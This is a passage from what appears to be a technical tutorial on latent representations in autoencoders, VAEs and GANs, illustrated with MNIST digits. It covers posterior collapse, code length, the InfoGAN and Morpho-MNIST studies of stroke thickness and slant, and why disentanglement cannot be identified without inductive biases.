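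The noise and the penalty together help to close the gaps. Since *z* varies with each draw, the decoder has to rebuild the image from a cloud of codes around *μ*. The encoder could separate the clouds of different images by shrinking them or moving them far from zero, but either change would increase the penalty. The clouds therefore overlap around zero, and the decoder is trained on most of the codes between their centers. To generate a new image, one can draw a code from the standard normal distribution and decode it.

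Some gaps usually remain because the penalty applies to each image separately, which does not ensure that the clouds together match the standard normal. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) note in *ARD-VAE* that the clouds often don't match it, leaving "pockets/holes" in the latent space. Closing every gap would have a drawback for digits, because the decoder would have to fill the space between the separate pieces that Brown and colleagues found.

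The VAE's axes are less arbitrary than those of a plain autoencoder. The standard normal is the same in every direction, so it favours no axes, but the encoder favours some by adding noise to each dimension independently. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) proves that the columns of the best linear VAE's decoder are the PCA components, up to scaling, provided the eigenvalues are all different. This settles the choice of *Q* in the linear case, but the axes are again the directions of greatest variance, which may not match anything a person would name. The β-VAE and other variants change the penalty to get more meaningful axes.

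### Unused dimensions

If the encoder sets *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1 in some dimension for every image, that dimension adds nothing to the KL divergence term of the loss, but it also carries no information about the image. The decoder receives only noise there and learns to ignore it. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

A dimension stays in use only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. In a common version of the VAE, the first term of the objective is the squared error divided by −2*s*², plus a term that does not depend on the reconstruction. *s*² is the variance of the noise the model assumes in each pixel. When *s*² is large, reconstruction errors have little effect on the objective and the penalty dominates. In the linear case, the formula in Lucas and colleagues implies that a PCA component stays in use only if its variance is greater than *s*².

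In the two-pixel images from the previous section, total ink had a variance of 9 and contrast had a variance of 1. If *s*² is 2, the VAE uses a dimension for total ink, and the one for contrast collapses. If *s*² is 0.5, it uses both. Contrast distinguished the categories in the two-category example, so a collapsed dimension can correspond to a property that matters.

Lucas and colleagues proved that in linear VAEs the penalty, which many researchers had blamed for posterior collapse, adds no local maxima (solutions that no small change can improve). The local maxima where training can get stuck already exist when one maximises log *p*(*x*) directly. The researchers recommend letting training adjust *s*² along with the weights, and report that the assumed noise is also crucial in deep VAEs.

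Collapse can also be useful, because it lets the network leave spare dimensions unused. Kingma and Welling found that unnecessary latent dimensions did not cause overfitting, and attributed this to the penalty. An unused dimension is easy to recognise, since changing it does not affect the decoded image.

### How long should the code be?

The designer of an autoencoder usually has to choose the size of the bottleneck before training, whereas with PCA one can decide how many components to keep after computing them all. Saha and colleagues say the size is usually chosen by trial and error, and cite studies in which the wrong size made a model less accurate and its latent dimensions harder to interpret.

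If the code is too short, different images get nearly the same code and the decoder loses the details that distinguish them. Zhan and colleagues trained an MNIST autoencoder whose latent dimensions are ordered by variance, so they could decode from only the first few. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the autoencoder scored 56.8 with 8 dimensions, 49.5 with 12 and 45.4 with 24, so the first four added dimensions helped more than the next twelve.

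If the code is too long, it stops summarising the image. With 784 units in the bottleneck, the network could copy every pixel and have no error at all, but its code would be as hard to interpret as the image itself. (A sparse autoencoder can have an even longer code, because it keeps most of the numbers at zero.)

A short code encourages a network to summarise its input, but even a very short one doesn't guarantee it. An encoder could in principle number the 60,000 training images, and the decoder could look up each image by its number. These labels need only 16 bits each, and computers often use 32 bits to store a single number. Sander Dieleman explains in *Generative modelling in latent space* that limited precision and added noise restrict how much one latent number can hold, but that neural networks' tendency to learn fairly simple functions restricts it more.

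Another approach is to make the bottleneck deliberately large and count how many dimensions the network uses. Zhan and colleagues did this for MNIST with a 24-dimensional bottleneck. Their training penalises variance more heavily in later dimensions and keeps distances in the latent space close to distances along the data's surface. About 11 dimensions held 99% of the variance in the code, and about 14 held 99.9%. Four other methods with the same bottleneck gave between 8 and 24 dimensions at the 99% level. On artificial images with four and five known factors of variation, their method found exactly four and five dimensions, while the other methods found too many. The MNIST result is close to the nearest-neighbour estimates of Pope and colleagues, though nobody knows the true number for handwriting.

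### Latent codes in image generators

The autoencoders inside image generators have much longer codes. Dieleman (April 2025) describes an encoder that turns a colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels into a 32 × 32 grid with 8 numbers at each position. This reduces the picture's 196,608 values by a factor of 24, to 8,192, which is still hundreds of times longer than the code needed for a digit.

Engineers could compress pictures further, but a second network has to learn to generate the codes, which is easier if the codes keep some of the picture's structure. File formats such as JPEG save space with a final step that gives frequent patterns shorter labels, but a small change in the picture can then alter much of the compressed file, which makes it hard for a network to model. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, a longer code gives better reconstructions but leaves the second network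 with more to learn. There is no way to measure how hard a code is to model without much computation, so engineers have to train large generators repeatedly to find a good length.

Many of these autoencoders keep the VAE's penalty but reduce its weight, usually by several orders of magnitude, because at full weight it would make the reconstructions much worse. At one ten-thousandth of the normal weight, the 0.82 nats in the example above would add only 0.00008 to the loss. Dieleman argues that the penalty then does little more than prevent extreme values, and that these models are still called "variational" mostly for historical reasons.

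An autoencoder trained only to minimise squared error produces blurry pictures, because fine texture contributes little to that error. Most designs therefore add an error that compares the original and the reconstruction after passing both through another trained network. They also add a network trained to distinguish reconstructions from real pictures. The code can then record that an area is grass, and the decoder can generate the individual blades. Viewers rarely notice that these differ from the blades in the original.

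Dieleman calls the resulting latent codes "advanced pixels." When researchers displayed codes from Stable Diffusion as colours, the results looked like noisy, low-resolution versions of the original pictures, with the animals still easy to recognise. Each position in the grid encodes one small area of the picture, and may include its texture but not which animal it shows. Some newer designs replace the grid with a short sequence of codes ordered from coarse to fine. Dieleman considers these codes more abstract, somewhere between advanced pixels and the single code of an early VAE.

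## Do latent dimensions capture the thickness and shape of handwritten digits?

Since at least 2000, researchers have reported latent dimensions for the loops, slant, width and stroke thickness of handwritten digits. At first they identified these dimensions by comparing images by eye and naming what changed. Later they wrote programs to measure such properties in an image. In one set of models measured this way, one dimension represented largely slant alone on ordinary MNIST digits, but thickness had a similarly separate dimension only when the researchers exaggerated it in the training images.

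### Isomap and the handwritten 2

*A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) presents Isomap, a method of dimensionality reduction. Like PCA, Isomap gives every image a short list of coordinates, but it measures distances along the curved surface on which the images lie.

Isomap first connects each image to its neighbours, which are either all images within a fixed distance or the *K* nearest ones. It then finds the shortest path between every pair of images through these connections and adds up the lengths of the steps. Finally, it places the images in a space with few dimensions so that the straight-line distances match the path lengths as closely as possible. To do this, it puts the squared path lengths in a matrix *S* and computes

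$$B = -\tfrac{1}{2}HSH,$$

where *H* is a matrix that subtracts averages. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of *B* with the largest eigenvalues. If we used ordinary straight-line distances instead of path lengths, this last step would give the same result as PCA.

The strokes discussed earlier differ only in slant, with one drawn at every degree from −30 to 30. In pixel space, the stroke at −30 degrees is about as far from the stroke at 0 as from the stroke at 30, but the path through the intermediate strokes is about twice as long to the stroke at 30. Isomap uses path lengths, so it can place all the strokes along a line in order of slant, which PCA cannot do.

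Tenenbaum and his co-authors tested Isomap on 698 artificial images of a face whose pose and lighting they knew. Its three coordinates had correlations of 0.99 with the left-right pose, 0.90 with the up-down pose and 0.92 with the direction of the light. They also applied it to 1,000 handwritten 2s from MNIST, but had no known values to compare with those coordinates. They interpreted the first coordinate as the loop at the bottom of the 2 and the second as the arch at the top, based on how the images were arranged.

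These two coordinates describe recognisable features of shape, but they leave much out. Tenenbaum and his co-authors wrote that the digits lack a clear manifold geometry and that they did not expect the data to have the same number of dimensions throughout. Several "tendrils" stuck out from the main mass of images. Along each one, an extra stroke or ornament became more exaggerated towards the tip.

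They also measured the distance between 2s with a formula designed for handwriting recognition. The formula discounts differences that do not matter for recognising a character. Such differences are unlikely to become leading coordinates, so the choice of formula partly determined what Isomap could find. Isomap also has no decoder, so nobody could change the loop coordinate of a given 2 and see how the rest of the digit changed.

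### InfoGAN and its three codes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes such a test possible because it produces new images. It trains a generator *G*, whose input is a list of random numbers *z*, against a second network, the discriminator *D*, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Their shared objective is

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

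where *x* is a real image. The discriminator raises *V* by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities, and the generator lowers *V* by producing images that the discriminator takes for real. If the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, even the best discriminator can only answer ½.

This objective does not require any single number in *z* to control a recognisable property. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, therefore split the generator's input into noise *z* and a short latent code *c*, and rewarded the generator for producing images from which one can recover *c*. They measured this with the mutual information

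$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c|x).$$

Here *x* is the generated image, *H*(*c*) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the image, and *H*(*c*|*x*) is the uncertainty after seeing it. If the image does not depend on the code, the two uncertainties are equal and the mutual information is zero.

To calculate it exactly, one would need to know the probability of every code given an image. Chen and colleagues instead trained a third network, *Q*, to guess the code from the image, and used the lower bound

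$$L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|x)] + H(c) \le I(c;x).$$

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of codes given an image and the distribution that *Q* outputs, so it is zero when the two distributions match. The full objective is *V* − *λL*ᵢ, where *λ* sets the weight given to the mutual information. *G* and *Q* minimise this objective, and *D* maximises it.

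If the code is one of ten equally likely categories, its uncertainty is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. The bound is ln 0.9 + 2.30 ≈ 2.20 if *Q* always gives the correct category a probability of 0.9, and zero if *Q* gives every category a probability of 0.1. On MNIST, the bound quickly reached about 2.30, so the generated images contained nearly all the information about the category. In an ordinary GAN with an added *Q* network, the category and the images had little mutual information.

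For MNIST, the generator received 62 noise numbers, a categorical code *c*₁ with ten values, and two continuous codes, *c*₂ and *c*₃, between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues hoped the continuous codes would capture the digit's angle and stroke thickness. In their latent traversals, *c*₂ rotated the digits and *c*₃ changed their width, but no code controlled thickness separately.

Thickness did change, however. Chen and colleagues remark that when the generator rotated or stretched a digit, it also adjusted details such as thickness and stroke style, which kept the images looking natural. They counted this as a strength, and it is useful for generating digits, but it makes the codes harder to interpret because *c*₂ and *c*₃ affect thickness as well as the properties they are named after.

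They also varied the continuous codes from −2 to 2, well outside the range used in training, and the digits still looked sensible. They judged all these results by eye. In the paper's tests on faces and chairs, they trained the model five times for each property and showed the run that most resembled earlier results from labelled data. The pictures therefore show that the method can produce interpretable codes, but little about how often it does.

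### Why digit class suits a categorical code

Digit class is the part of a digit's shape that determines which numeral it is. Unlike slant, it does not vary gradually, since there are no numerals between a 3 and a 4. It also has no natural order that would put a 7 closer to an 8 than to a 1.

InfoGAN's categorical code consists of ten numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. The generator therefore receives only ten settings of this code, and it is never trained to produce an image halfway between two of them. If the code for class were continuous, gradually changing it from one digit to another would have to produce images in the gaps that Brown and colleagues described.

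Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, works out what happens in the simplest such case. A VAE with one latent dimension has to encode two equally common classes, each consisting of a single image. After centring, these images are *a* and −*a*. The encoder gives them normal distributions around *m* and −*m*, both with standard deviation *s*. The probability that a code *z* came from the first image is

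$$r(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2mz/s^2}}.$$

The decoder with the smallest squared error outputs the average of the two images, weighted by their probabilities given *z*. This average is *a* tanh(*mz*/*s*²).

With *m* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.6, a code of 0.45 has an 88% probability of belonging to the first image, so the output is 88% of that image and 12% of the other. A code of zero gives an even mixture, like the faint X from the averaged strokes. A weaker penalty narrows the zone of mixed images, but Kalinin shows that in this model the zone never disappears. A latent traversal across it shows one digit, then a short blurry transition, then the other digit.

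Changing InfoGAN's categorical code mostly changed which digit it generated. After training, Chen and colleagues matched each of the code's ten categories to a digit and used *Q* as a classifier, which misclassified 5% of MNIST images. They trained the network without labels, but they gave it ten equally probable categories, which roughly matches the composition of MNIST, so the result depended on some knowledge of the data.

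A digit's class also leaves out much of its shape. The class "2" includes digits with and without a loop, and Isomap's first coordinate described that difference.

### How a program measures a digit

In *Morpho-MNIST* (2019), Castro, Tan and colleagues replaced visual judgement with measurements of five properties: stroke length, stroke thickness, slant, width and height. At 28 × 28 pixels, a stroke is only a few pixels wide, so their program first enlarges the image to 112 × 112. It then makes every pixel either ink or background, with the threshold at half the image's brightness range.

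For each ink pixel, the program calculates the distance to the nearest edge of the stroke. Pixels equally far from two or more edge points form the skeleton, a thin line along the middle of the stroke that approximates the path of the pen. The program measures the length of the stroke along this skeleton.

The distance from a skeleton pixel to the edge of the stroke is half the stroke's width at that point, so the digit's thickness is twice the average of this distance over the skeleton. For example, if every skeleton pixel is 1.5 pixels from the edge, the thickness is 3 pixels. If half of them are 1 pixel from the edge and the other half 2 pixels, the thickness is also 3 pixels, so the measure does not distinguish an even stroke from an uneven one.

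For the slant, let *x*ᵢⱼ be the brightness of the pixel in column *i* and row *j*, and let *ī* and *j̄* be the coordinates of the centre of the ink. The slant is the angle

$$\alpha = \arctan\left(-\frac{S_{12}}{S_{22}}\right), \quad S_{12} = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}(i-\bar{\imath})(j-\bar{\jmath}), \quad S_{22} = \sum_{i,j} x_{ij}(j-\bar{\jmath})^2.$$

If the ink moves half a pixel to the right for every row we go up, then *S*₁₂ = −0.5 *S*₂₂. The minus sign appears because row numbers increase downwards. The slant is arctan 0.5, or about 27 degrees. This angle describes a shear, which slides the rows sideways, rather than a rotation of the whole digit, so InfoGAN's "rotation" is related to the slant that Castro and colleagues measured but not identical to it.

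Width and height come from a parallelogram around the digit, with a horizontal top and bottom and sides that lean at the angle *α*. In each direction, it covers the middle 98% of the ink. Using an upright rectangle would overstate the width of leaning digits. For example, a thin stroke 20 pixels high with a slant of 30 degrees would need a rectangle more than 11 pixels wide.

### Two ways to compare codes with measurements

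With these measurements, one can ask how closely a latent dimension follows thickness. An ordinary correlation can mislead if several dimensions vary together. Castro and colleagues therefore used the partial correlation, which is the correlation between one latent dimension and one property after removing what the other latent dimensions can predict about both with a linear formula. For a property *y* and two dimensions *c*₂ and *c*₃, it is

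$$r_{yc_2\cdot c_3} = \frac{r_{yc_2} - r_{yc_3}r_{c_2c_3}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{yc_3}^2)(1-r_{c_2c_3}^2)}},$$

where each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation.

Suppose thickness has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the two dimensions, and the dimensions have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Controlling for the other dimension, the partial correlation between thickness and *c*₂ is only (0.6 − 0.48)/0.48 = 0.25, even though *c*₂ is related to thickness. Castro and colleagues point out that a value near zero can mean that the dimension is entangled with others and adds little on its own.

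They also used the mutual information gap (MIG), a measure that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, had proposed. For each property *y*, one calculates how much information every latent dimension gives about it. The score is the lead of the best dimension over the second-best, divided by the total uncertainty about the property:

$$\mathrm{MIG}(y) = \frac{I(c_{\text{best}};y) - I(c_{\text{second}};y)}{H(y)}.$$

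If the uncertainty is 2 nats and the two best dimensions give 1.2 and 0.2 nats, the score is 0.5. If both give 1.2, the score is zero, even though each is quite informative. A model's overall MIG is the average of its scores over all properties.

A high MIG shows that one dimension describes a property much better than any other dimension does, but that dimension may also describe other properties. If a single dimension encoded both thickness and height, both properties could score well even though the dimension was entangled.

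### Slant, thickness and damage in three models

Castro and colleagues trained three InfoGANs with different codes and training images. Their preprint, *Morpho-MNIST* (2018), gives the overall scores:

| Model | Codes | Training images | Overall MIG on test images | Overall MIG on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-A | one ten-way, two continuous | plain digits | 0.0582 | 0.0641 |
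| InfoGAN-B | one ten-way, three continuous | plain, thinned and thickened digits | 0.1748 | 0.1762 |
| InfoGAN-C | one ten-way, two continuous, two binary | plain, swollen and fractured digits | 0.0507 | – |

InfoGAN-A had the same types of codes and the same training data as the original MNIST experiment. One of its ten categories clearly corresponded to the digit 1, with its narrow shape and short stroke. Thickness was highly entangled, with no single code standing out for it. InfoGAN-A encoded slant mostly in *c*₃, whereas in Chen and colleagues' model *c*₂ encoded rotation and *c*₃ encoded width. The numbering of the codes therefore has no fixed meaning, and anyone who retrains a model has to identify them again.

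For InfoGAN-B, Castro and colleagues made a third of the training digits about 70% thinner and another third about twice as thick, so that a 3-pixel stroke became roughly 1 or 6 pixels wide. They left the remaining third unchanged. They also added a third continuous code. The model represented thickness and slant in separate codes, but the paper is inconsistent about which code is which. Its text says thickness was mainly in *c*₃ and slant mainly in *c*₄, while the caption of its latent traversal figure reverses the two.

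The codes only partly separated the properties. The code for thickness also tracked height, because thicker digits tend to be taller, and the ten-way code captured a noticeable part of the slant. InfoGAN-B's overall MIG of about 0.17 is three times InfoGAN-A's but still low, since the maximum is 1. Some of the shortfall was probably unavoidable, because five properties had to share three continuous codes and one categorical code.

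We can't tell which change led to a separate code for thickness, because InfoGAN-B differed from InfoGAN-A in two ways. It had an extra code, which could represent thickness, and its training data included randomly altered digits, which made thickness vary far more and made it largely independent of the writer and the digit. Castro and colleagues expected this independence to help the model separate thickness from the other properties. Their result is good evidence that an InfoGAN can isolate thickness without labels when thickness is prominent and independent in the data. The experiment measured only one model of ordinary handwriting, and that model did not isolate thickness.

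Castro and colleagues trained InfoGAN-C on a dataset that included local damage. In some images, they swelled the stroke around a random point, and in others they cut three small breaks into it. They gave the model two binary codes, hoping that one would capture swelling and the other fractures. The binary codes did not isolate either, and the ten-way code was less clearly separated than in the other two models. The overall MIG was 0.0507.

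The images did contain enough information to identify the damage, since a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, learned from labels to tell normal digits from swollen or fractured ones with 97.5% accuracy. InfoGAN-C probably fell short because its objective only requires *Q* to recover the binary codes, and the generator can meet that requirement with any visible difference between images. Someone who knew the design but had not measured the result might have assumed that the two binary codes detected damage.

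Measurements of the test images show which codes *Q* assigns to a digit, but not how changing a code affects a generated image. For InfoGAN-A and InfoGAN-B, Castro and colleagues also drew 1,000 random codes, generated images from them and measured those images. The pattern of partial correlations was almost the same as before, so the networks inferred and generated these properties consistently. This is stronger evidence than a few rows of pictures, though the measurements only make sense if the generated images look enough like digits.

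Castro and colleagues studied single trained models and warn that the results may not hold for other datasets, for InfoGANs in general or even for another run of the same set-up. They trained each model for 20 passes through the data and did not tune the settings. The gap between 0.06 and 0.17 might therefore be larger or smaller if the experiment were repeated.

### What a whole code captures

A model can represent variation in thickness and slant without giving either its own dimension, as in the earlier code that stored their sum and difference. Castro and colleagues drew 10,000 images from each of three other models, one β-VAE and two GANs, to examine how much of the variation whole codes capture. They tested whether the five measurements had the same joint distribution in the generated images as in the MNIST test images, using a statistic that is close to zero if the distributions match.

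The test found no significant difference between real digits and those from the β-VAE or the first GAN, which both had 64 latent dimensions. The statistic, in thousandths, was 0.8 ± 1.6 for the β-VAE and 1.5 ± 1.7 for the GAN. It was 8.9 ± 1.8 for a GAN with only two latent dimensions, whose digits clearly did not match real ones. Two dimensions were too few for that GAN to reproduce the variety of shapes. Kalinin's analysis of VAEs likewise finds that a model with too few dimensions drops properties or mixes them.

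The training images also affect which thicknesses a code can represent. Castro and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a ten-number bottleneck only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels. They then gave it digits of all thicknesses and measured the originals and the reconstructions. The reconstructions of thick digits were consistently thinner than the originals, and so closer to the digits in the training set.

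The reconstruction error also rose with thickness. Castro and colleagues used it to distinguish digits above the 3-pixel limit from those below it, with an area under the curve of 0.85. This means a randomly chosen thick digit had a larger error than a randomly chosen thin one 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The uncertainty of a digit classifier trained on the same thin digits gave only 0.67. Some of the reconstruction error might arise because thick digits have more ink, but this would not explain why the autoencoder redrew them thinner.

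Reconstructions of thin digits alone would not have shown this limit. The measurements provide evidence about the model's training data as well as its code, because someone who did not know about the 3-pixel rule could have inferred from them that the training digits were thin.

### Telling the model about thickness

Researchers still use the Morpho-MNIST measurements, but several recent studies give the model the measured properties instead of testing whether it learns them on its own. *Causal Schrödinger Bridges* (2026) treats thickness as a known cause of the pixel values. Its method is designed to change a digit's thickness while preserving the rest of the writing style. The average absolute error between the requested and achieved thickness was 0.299, lower than the comparison method's.

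*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) describes twelve generative models that receive the digit, its thickness, its brightness and two colours as inputs. The researchers trained the models on four artificial datasets in which these properties influence one another in different ways, then measured the generated images. When the researchers changed one property, only the models that used the correct causal relations also changed the properties that depend on it while leaving its causes alone. If thickness influences brightness in the data, for example, making a digit thicker realistically also means changing its brightness.

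Labels do not guarantee separation either. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) divided a latent space into one part for the main task and another for a confounder, a property that happens to vary with the correct answer. In the baseline model on Morpho-MNIST, the part for the main task still held substantial information about the confounder. Methods that penalised dependence between the two parts separated them better.

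Some recent work still judges what a dimension controls by looking at the images. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) studied VAEs that keep most latent dimensions inactive for any one image. When class information was added to the training, images of the same digit used more consistent sets of dimensions. The paper identifies one dimension as thickness from latent traversals, and says another "may" control thickness for the digits 4 and 9. The Morpho-MNIST program could test both interpretations. *LeapFactual* (2025) uses it to score altered images of digits by the relative error in their thickness, slant and other measurements.

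Castro and colleagues suggest extending this approach to other data by writing suitable measurements for them. Thickness is easy to measure because a short program can calculate it from the pixels. However, researchers can only compare a latent dimension with properties that someone has thought to measure. A dimension may also correlate with a measured property because both depend on something else. InfoGAN-B's *c*₃ followed both thickness and height, so it may be closer to a code for how heavily and how large a digit is drawn.

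## Why does one latent dimension often mix several properties?

InfoGAN-B's code for thickness also varied with height, partly because thick digits tend to be taller. But a latent dimension can mix two properties even when they are unrelated in the data. A set of images is usually compatible with many sets of latent dimensions, and few of these match properties people have names for. Latent dimensions are called identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions determine them, apart from trivial changes such as a different order or a flipped sign.

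### Two descriptions of the same strokes

Consider straight strokes that differ only in thickness and slant. Let *t* be the thickness and *s* the slant, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A stroke with *t* = 1 and *s* = 0 is one standard deviation thicker than average and has an average slant. Suppose that *t* and *s* are independent and that each follows the standard normal distribution. Now define two new numbers:

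$$u = \frac{t+s}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{t-s}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both *u* and *v* have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *t* and *s*, which is zero. Since *u* and *v* are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so they are also independent standard normals. The change of coordinates turns the latent plane by 45 degrees and flips it, but the cloud of codes is round, so it looks the same afterward.

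Let *D*(*t*, *s*) be a decoder that draws the stroke. A second decoder can take *u* and *v*, undo the rotation, and then draw the same stroke:

$$D'(u,v) = D\!\left(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

If we feed random standard normal codes to both decoders, they produce the same images with the same probabilities, so even a billion images would give us no reason to prefer one description to the other.

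The latent traversals differ, however. Raising *t* by 1 makes the stroke thicker without changing its slant. Raising *u* by 1 increases both *t* and *s* by 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the stroke gets thicker and leans further. Raising *v* by 1 increases the thickness by 0.71 and reduces the slant by 0.71. Together, *u* and *v* fully determine the stroke's thickness and slant, but neither corresponds to just one of these properties.

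The plain autoencoder that stored a sum and a difference had the same ambiguity, but its training placed no conditions on the codes. Here the codes are independent and standard normal, as a VAE's prior specifies, and the ambiguity remains. A rotation by any other angle would work as well as one by 45 degrees.

### The general theorem

The rotation keeps *u* and *v* independent only because *t* and *s* are normally distributed, which makes the distribution of codes round. If *t* and *s* were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the codes would fill a square, and rotating it would give a diamond. *u* and *v* would then no longer be independent, because *v* has to be 0 at the corner where *u* is largest.

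This does not remove the ambiguity, because one can also bend the latent space. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that a mixed description exists for any independent factors of variation. Let *z* be a list of two or more factors with a density of the form *p*(*z*) = ∏ *p*(*z*ᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* from the latent space to itself such that

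$$f(z)\ \text{has the same distribution as}\ z, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j$$

almost everywhere. The second condition means that changing any one factor changes every number in the new code.

To build *f*, we first replace each factor with its percentile, which turns any distribution into an even spread between 0 and 1. We then convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal. The cloud of points is now round, so we can rotate or reflect it without changing its shape, using a matrix *A* that has no zero entries. Finally, we reverse the first two steps to return to the original distribution.

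For example, suppose thickness and slant are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a stroke has thickness 0.84 and slant 0.5. These values correspond to about 1 and 0 on the normal scale. Mixing them gives 0.71 and 0.71, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.76. The new numbers are again independent and evenly spread, and each depends on both thickness and slant.

Locatello and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such matrices by using *A* = *I* − 2*ww*ᵀ, where *w* is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. With two factors and *w* = (√0.146, √0.854), this matrix turns (*t*, *s*) into (*v*, −*u*), which is the 45-degree example again.

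Images alone don't determine whether *z* or *f*(*z*) produced them. If a learned code is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with respect to the other. The theorem holds even with unlimited images, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown in 1999 that one generally cannot recover independent signals after an arbitrary nonlinear function has mixed them.

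The theorem covers arbitrary models and data, so a method can still succeed in particular cases. It implies that any success must come from assumptions, called inductive biases. The method has to prefer certain solutions, and the data have to make the preferred solution the one we want.

### Why a VAE prefers some axes

Real networks do have such preferences. For example, the independent noise in a VAE's codes favours some axes over others.

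For example, suppose the decoder is linear and the model assumes pixel noise with a variance of 1. Raising *t* by 1 moves the image a squared distance of 9 in pixel space, and raising *s* by 1 moves it a squared distance of 1, at right angles to the first change. Because of the pixel noise, an image does not determine its code exactly. The uncertainties about *t* and *s* are independent, but those about *u* and *v* are correlated, and an encoder with independent noise cannot represent that correlation.

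We can calculate how much this costs. Let Λ be the matrix with 1 plus each squared distance on its diagonal and the inner product of the two pixel changes elsewhere. For the two descriptions it is

$$\Lambda_{t,s} = \begin{pmatrix}10 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda_{u,v} = \begin{pmatrix}6 & 4\\ 4 & 6\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the best independent noise, the VAE's objective is below the true log-probability of the image by ½ ln(Λ₁₁Λ₂₂ / det Λ). This gap is ½ ln(20/20) = 0 for *t* and *s*, and ½ ln(36/20) ≈ 0.29 nats for *u* and *v*. Training therefore favours the separate dimensions *t* and *s*, although both descriptions give every image the same probability.

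But the VAE's objective can favor axes that people would not choose. Suppose instead that *t* and *s* each move the image a squared distance of 5, and that the two pixel changes overlap, with an inner product of 4. The two matrices then swap places, and the objective favors *u* and *v* by the same 0.29 nats. If the changes are equally large and at right angles, the objective is the same for both pairs of axes.

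Lucas and colleagues proved that training a linear VAE favours latent dimensions aligned with the PCA directions. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* reports a similar effect that acts locally in nonlinear VAEs. For straight strokes through the centre, the PCA directions happen to separate thickness from slant. Thickening a stroke adds ink on both sides, while turning it adds as much ink on each side as it removes there, so the two pixel changes are at right angles. Real digits are less symmetrical, so their pixel changes can overlap, and the PCA directions may then mix thickness with slant.

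### Stronger penalties: β-VAE and β-TCVAE

Several methods try to strengthen the pressure towards separate dimensions. The β-VAE, which Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the VAE's penalty by a number *β* greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The idea is that a model with little capacity has to describe images efficiently, and that the most efficient description separates the factors of variation. The preference for PCA directions gives one reason why this may work and why it may fail.

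A larger *β* can make the model lose information about the data. If the decoder assumes pixel noise with a fixed variance, dividing the objective by *β* shows that a β-VAE is equivalent to an ordinary VAE that assumes *β* times as much noise variance. In the two-pixel example, an ordinary VAE kept dimensions for both total ink and contrast when the assumed noise variance was 0.5. With *β* = 4, the effective noise variance is 2, so the dimension for contrast collapses. The remaining dimension may appear to represent a single property partly because the model no longer represents contrast.

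To avoid this, one can penalise only the part of the KL term that measures dependence between dimensions. Let *q*(*z*) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. As Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, explain, the KL term averaged over all images splits into three parts:

$$I(x;z) \;+\; D_{KL}\Bigl(q(z)\,\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Bigr) \;+\; \sum_j D_{KL}\bigl(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\bigr).$$

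The mutual information *I*(*x*; *z*) measures how much information the code carries about the image. The middle term, the total correlation, is zero exactly when the latent dimensions are independent. The final sum measures how far each dimension's distribution is from a standard normal. A β-VAE penalises all three terms more heavily than a standard VAE does, including the information required to reconstruct the image.

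The β-TCVAE, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the mutual information gap, increases the weight of the total correlation alone. In the notation of Locatello and colleagues, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\bigl(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr) - \gamma\, D_{KL}\Bigl(q(z)\,\Big\|\prod_j q(z_j)\Bigr),$$

averaged over the images, where *γ* is positive. Calculating the total correlation exactly would require the whole training set at every step, so the β-TCVAE estimates it from random samples of images. A related method, FactorVAE, uses the same penalty but trains an extra network to estimate it.

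For two normally distributed dimensions with correlation *ρ*, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − *ρ*²). It is 0.51 nats when the correlation is 0.8, so the penalty discourages dimensions that rise and fall together. But the total correlation is zero both for *t* and *s* and for *u* and *v*, so the penalty favors neither pair. Any preference has to come from elsewhere, such as the encoder's noise.

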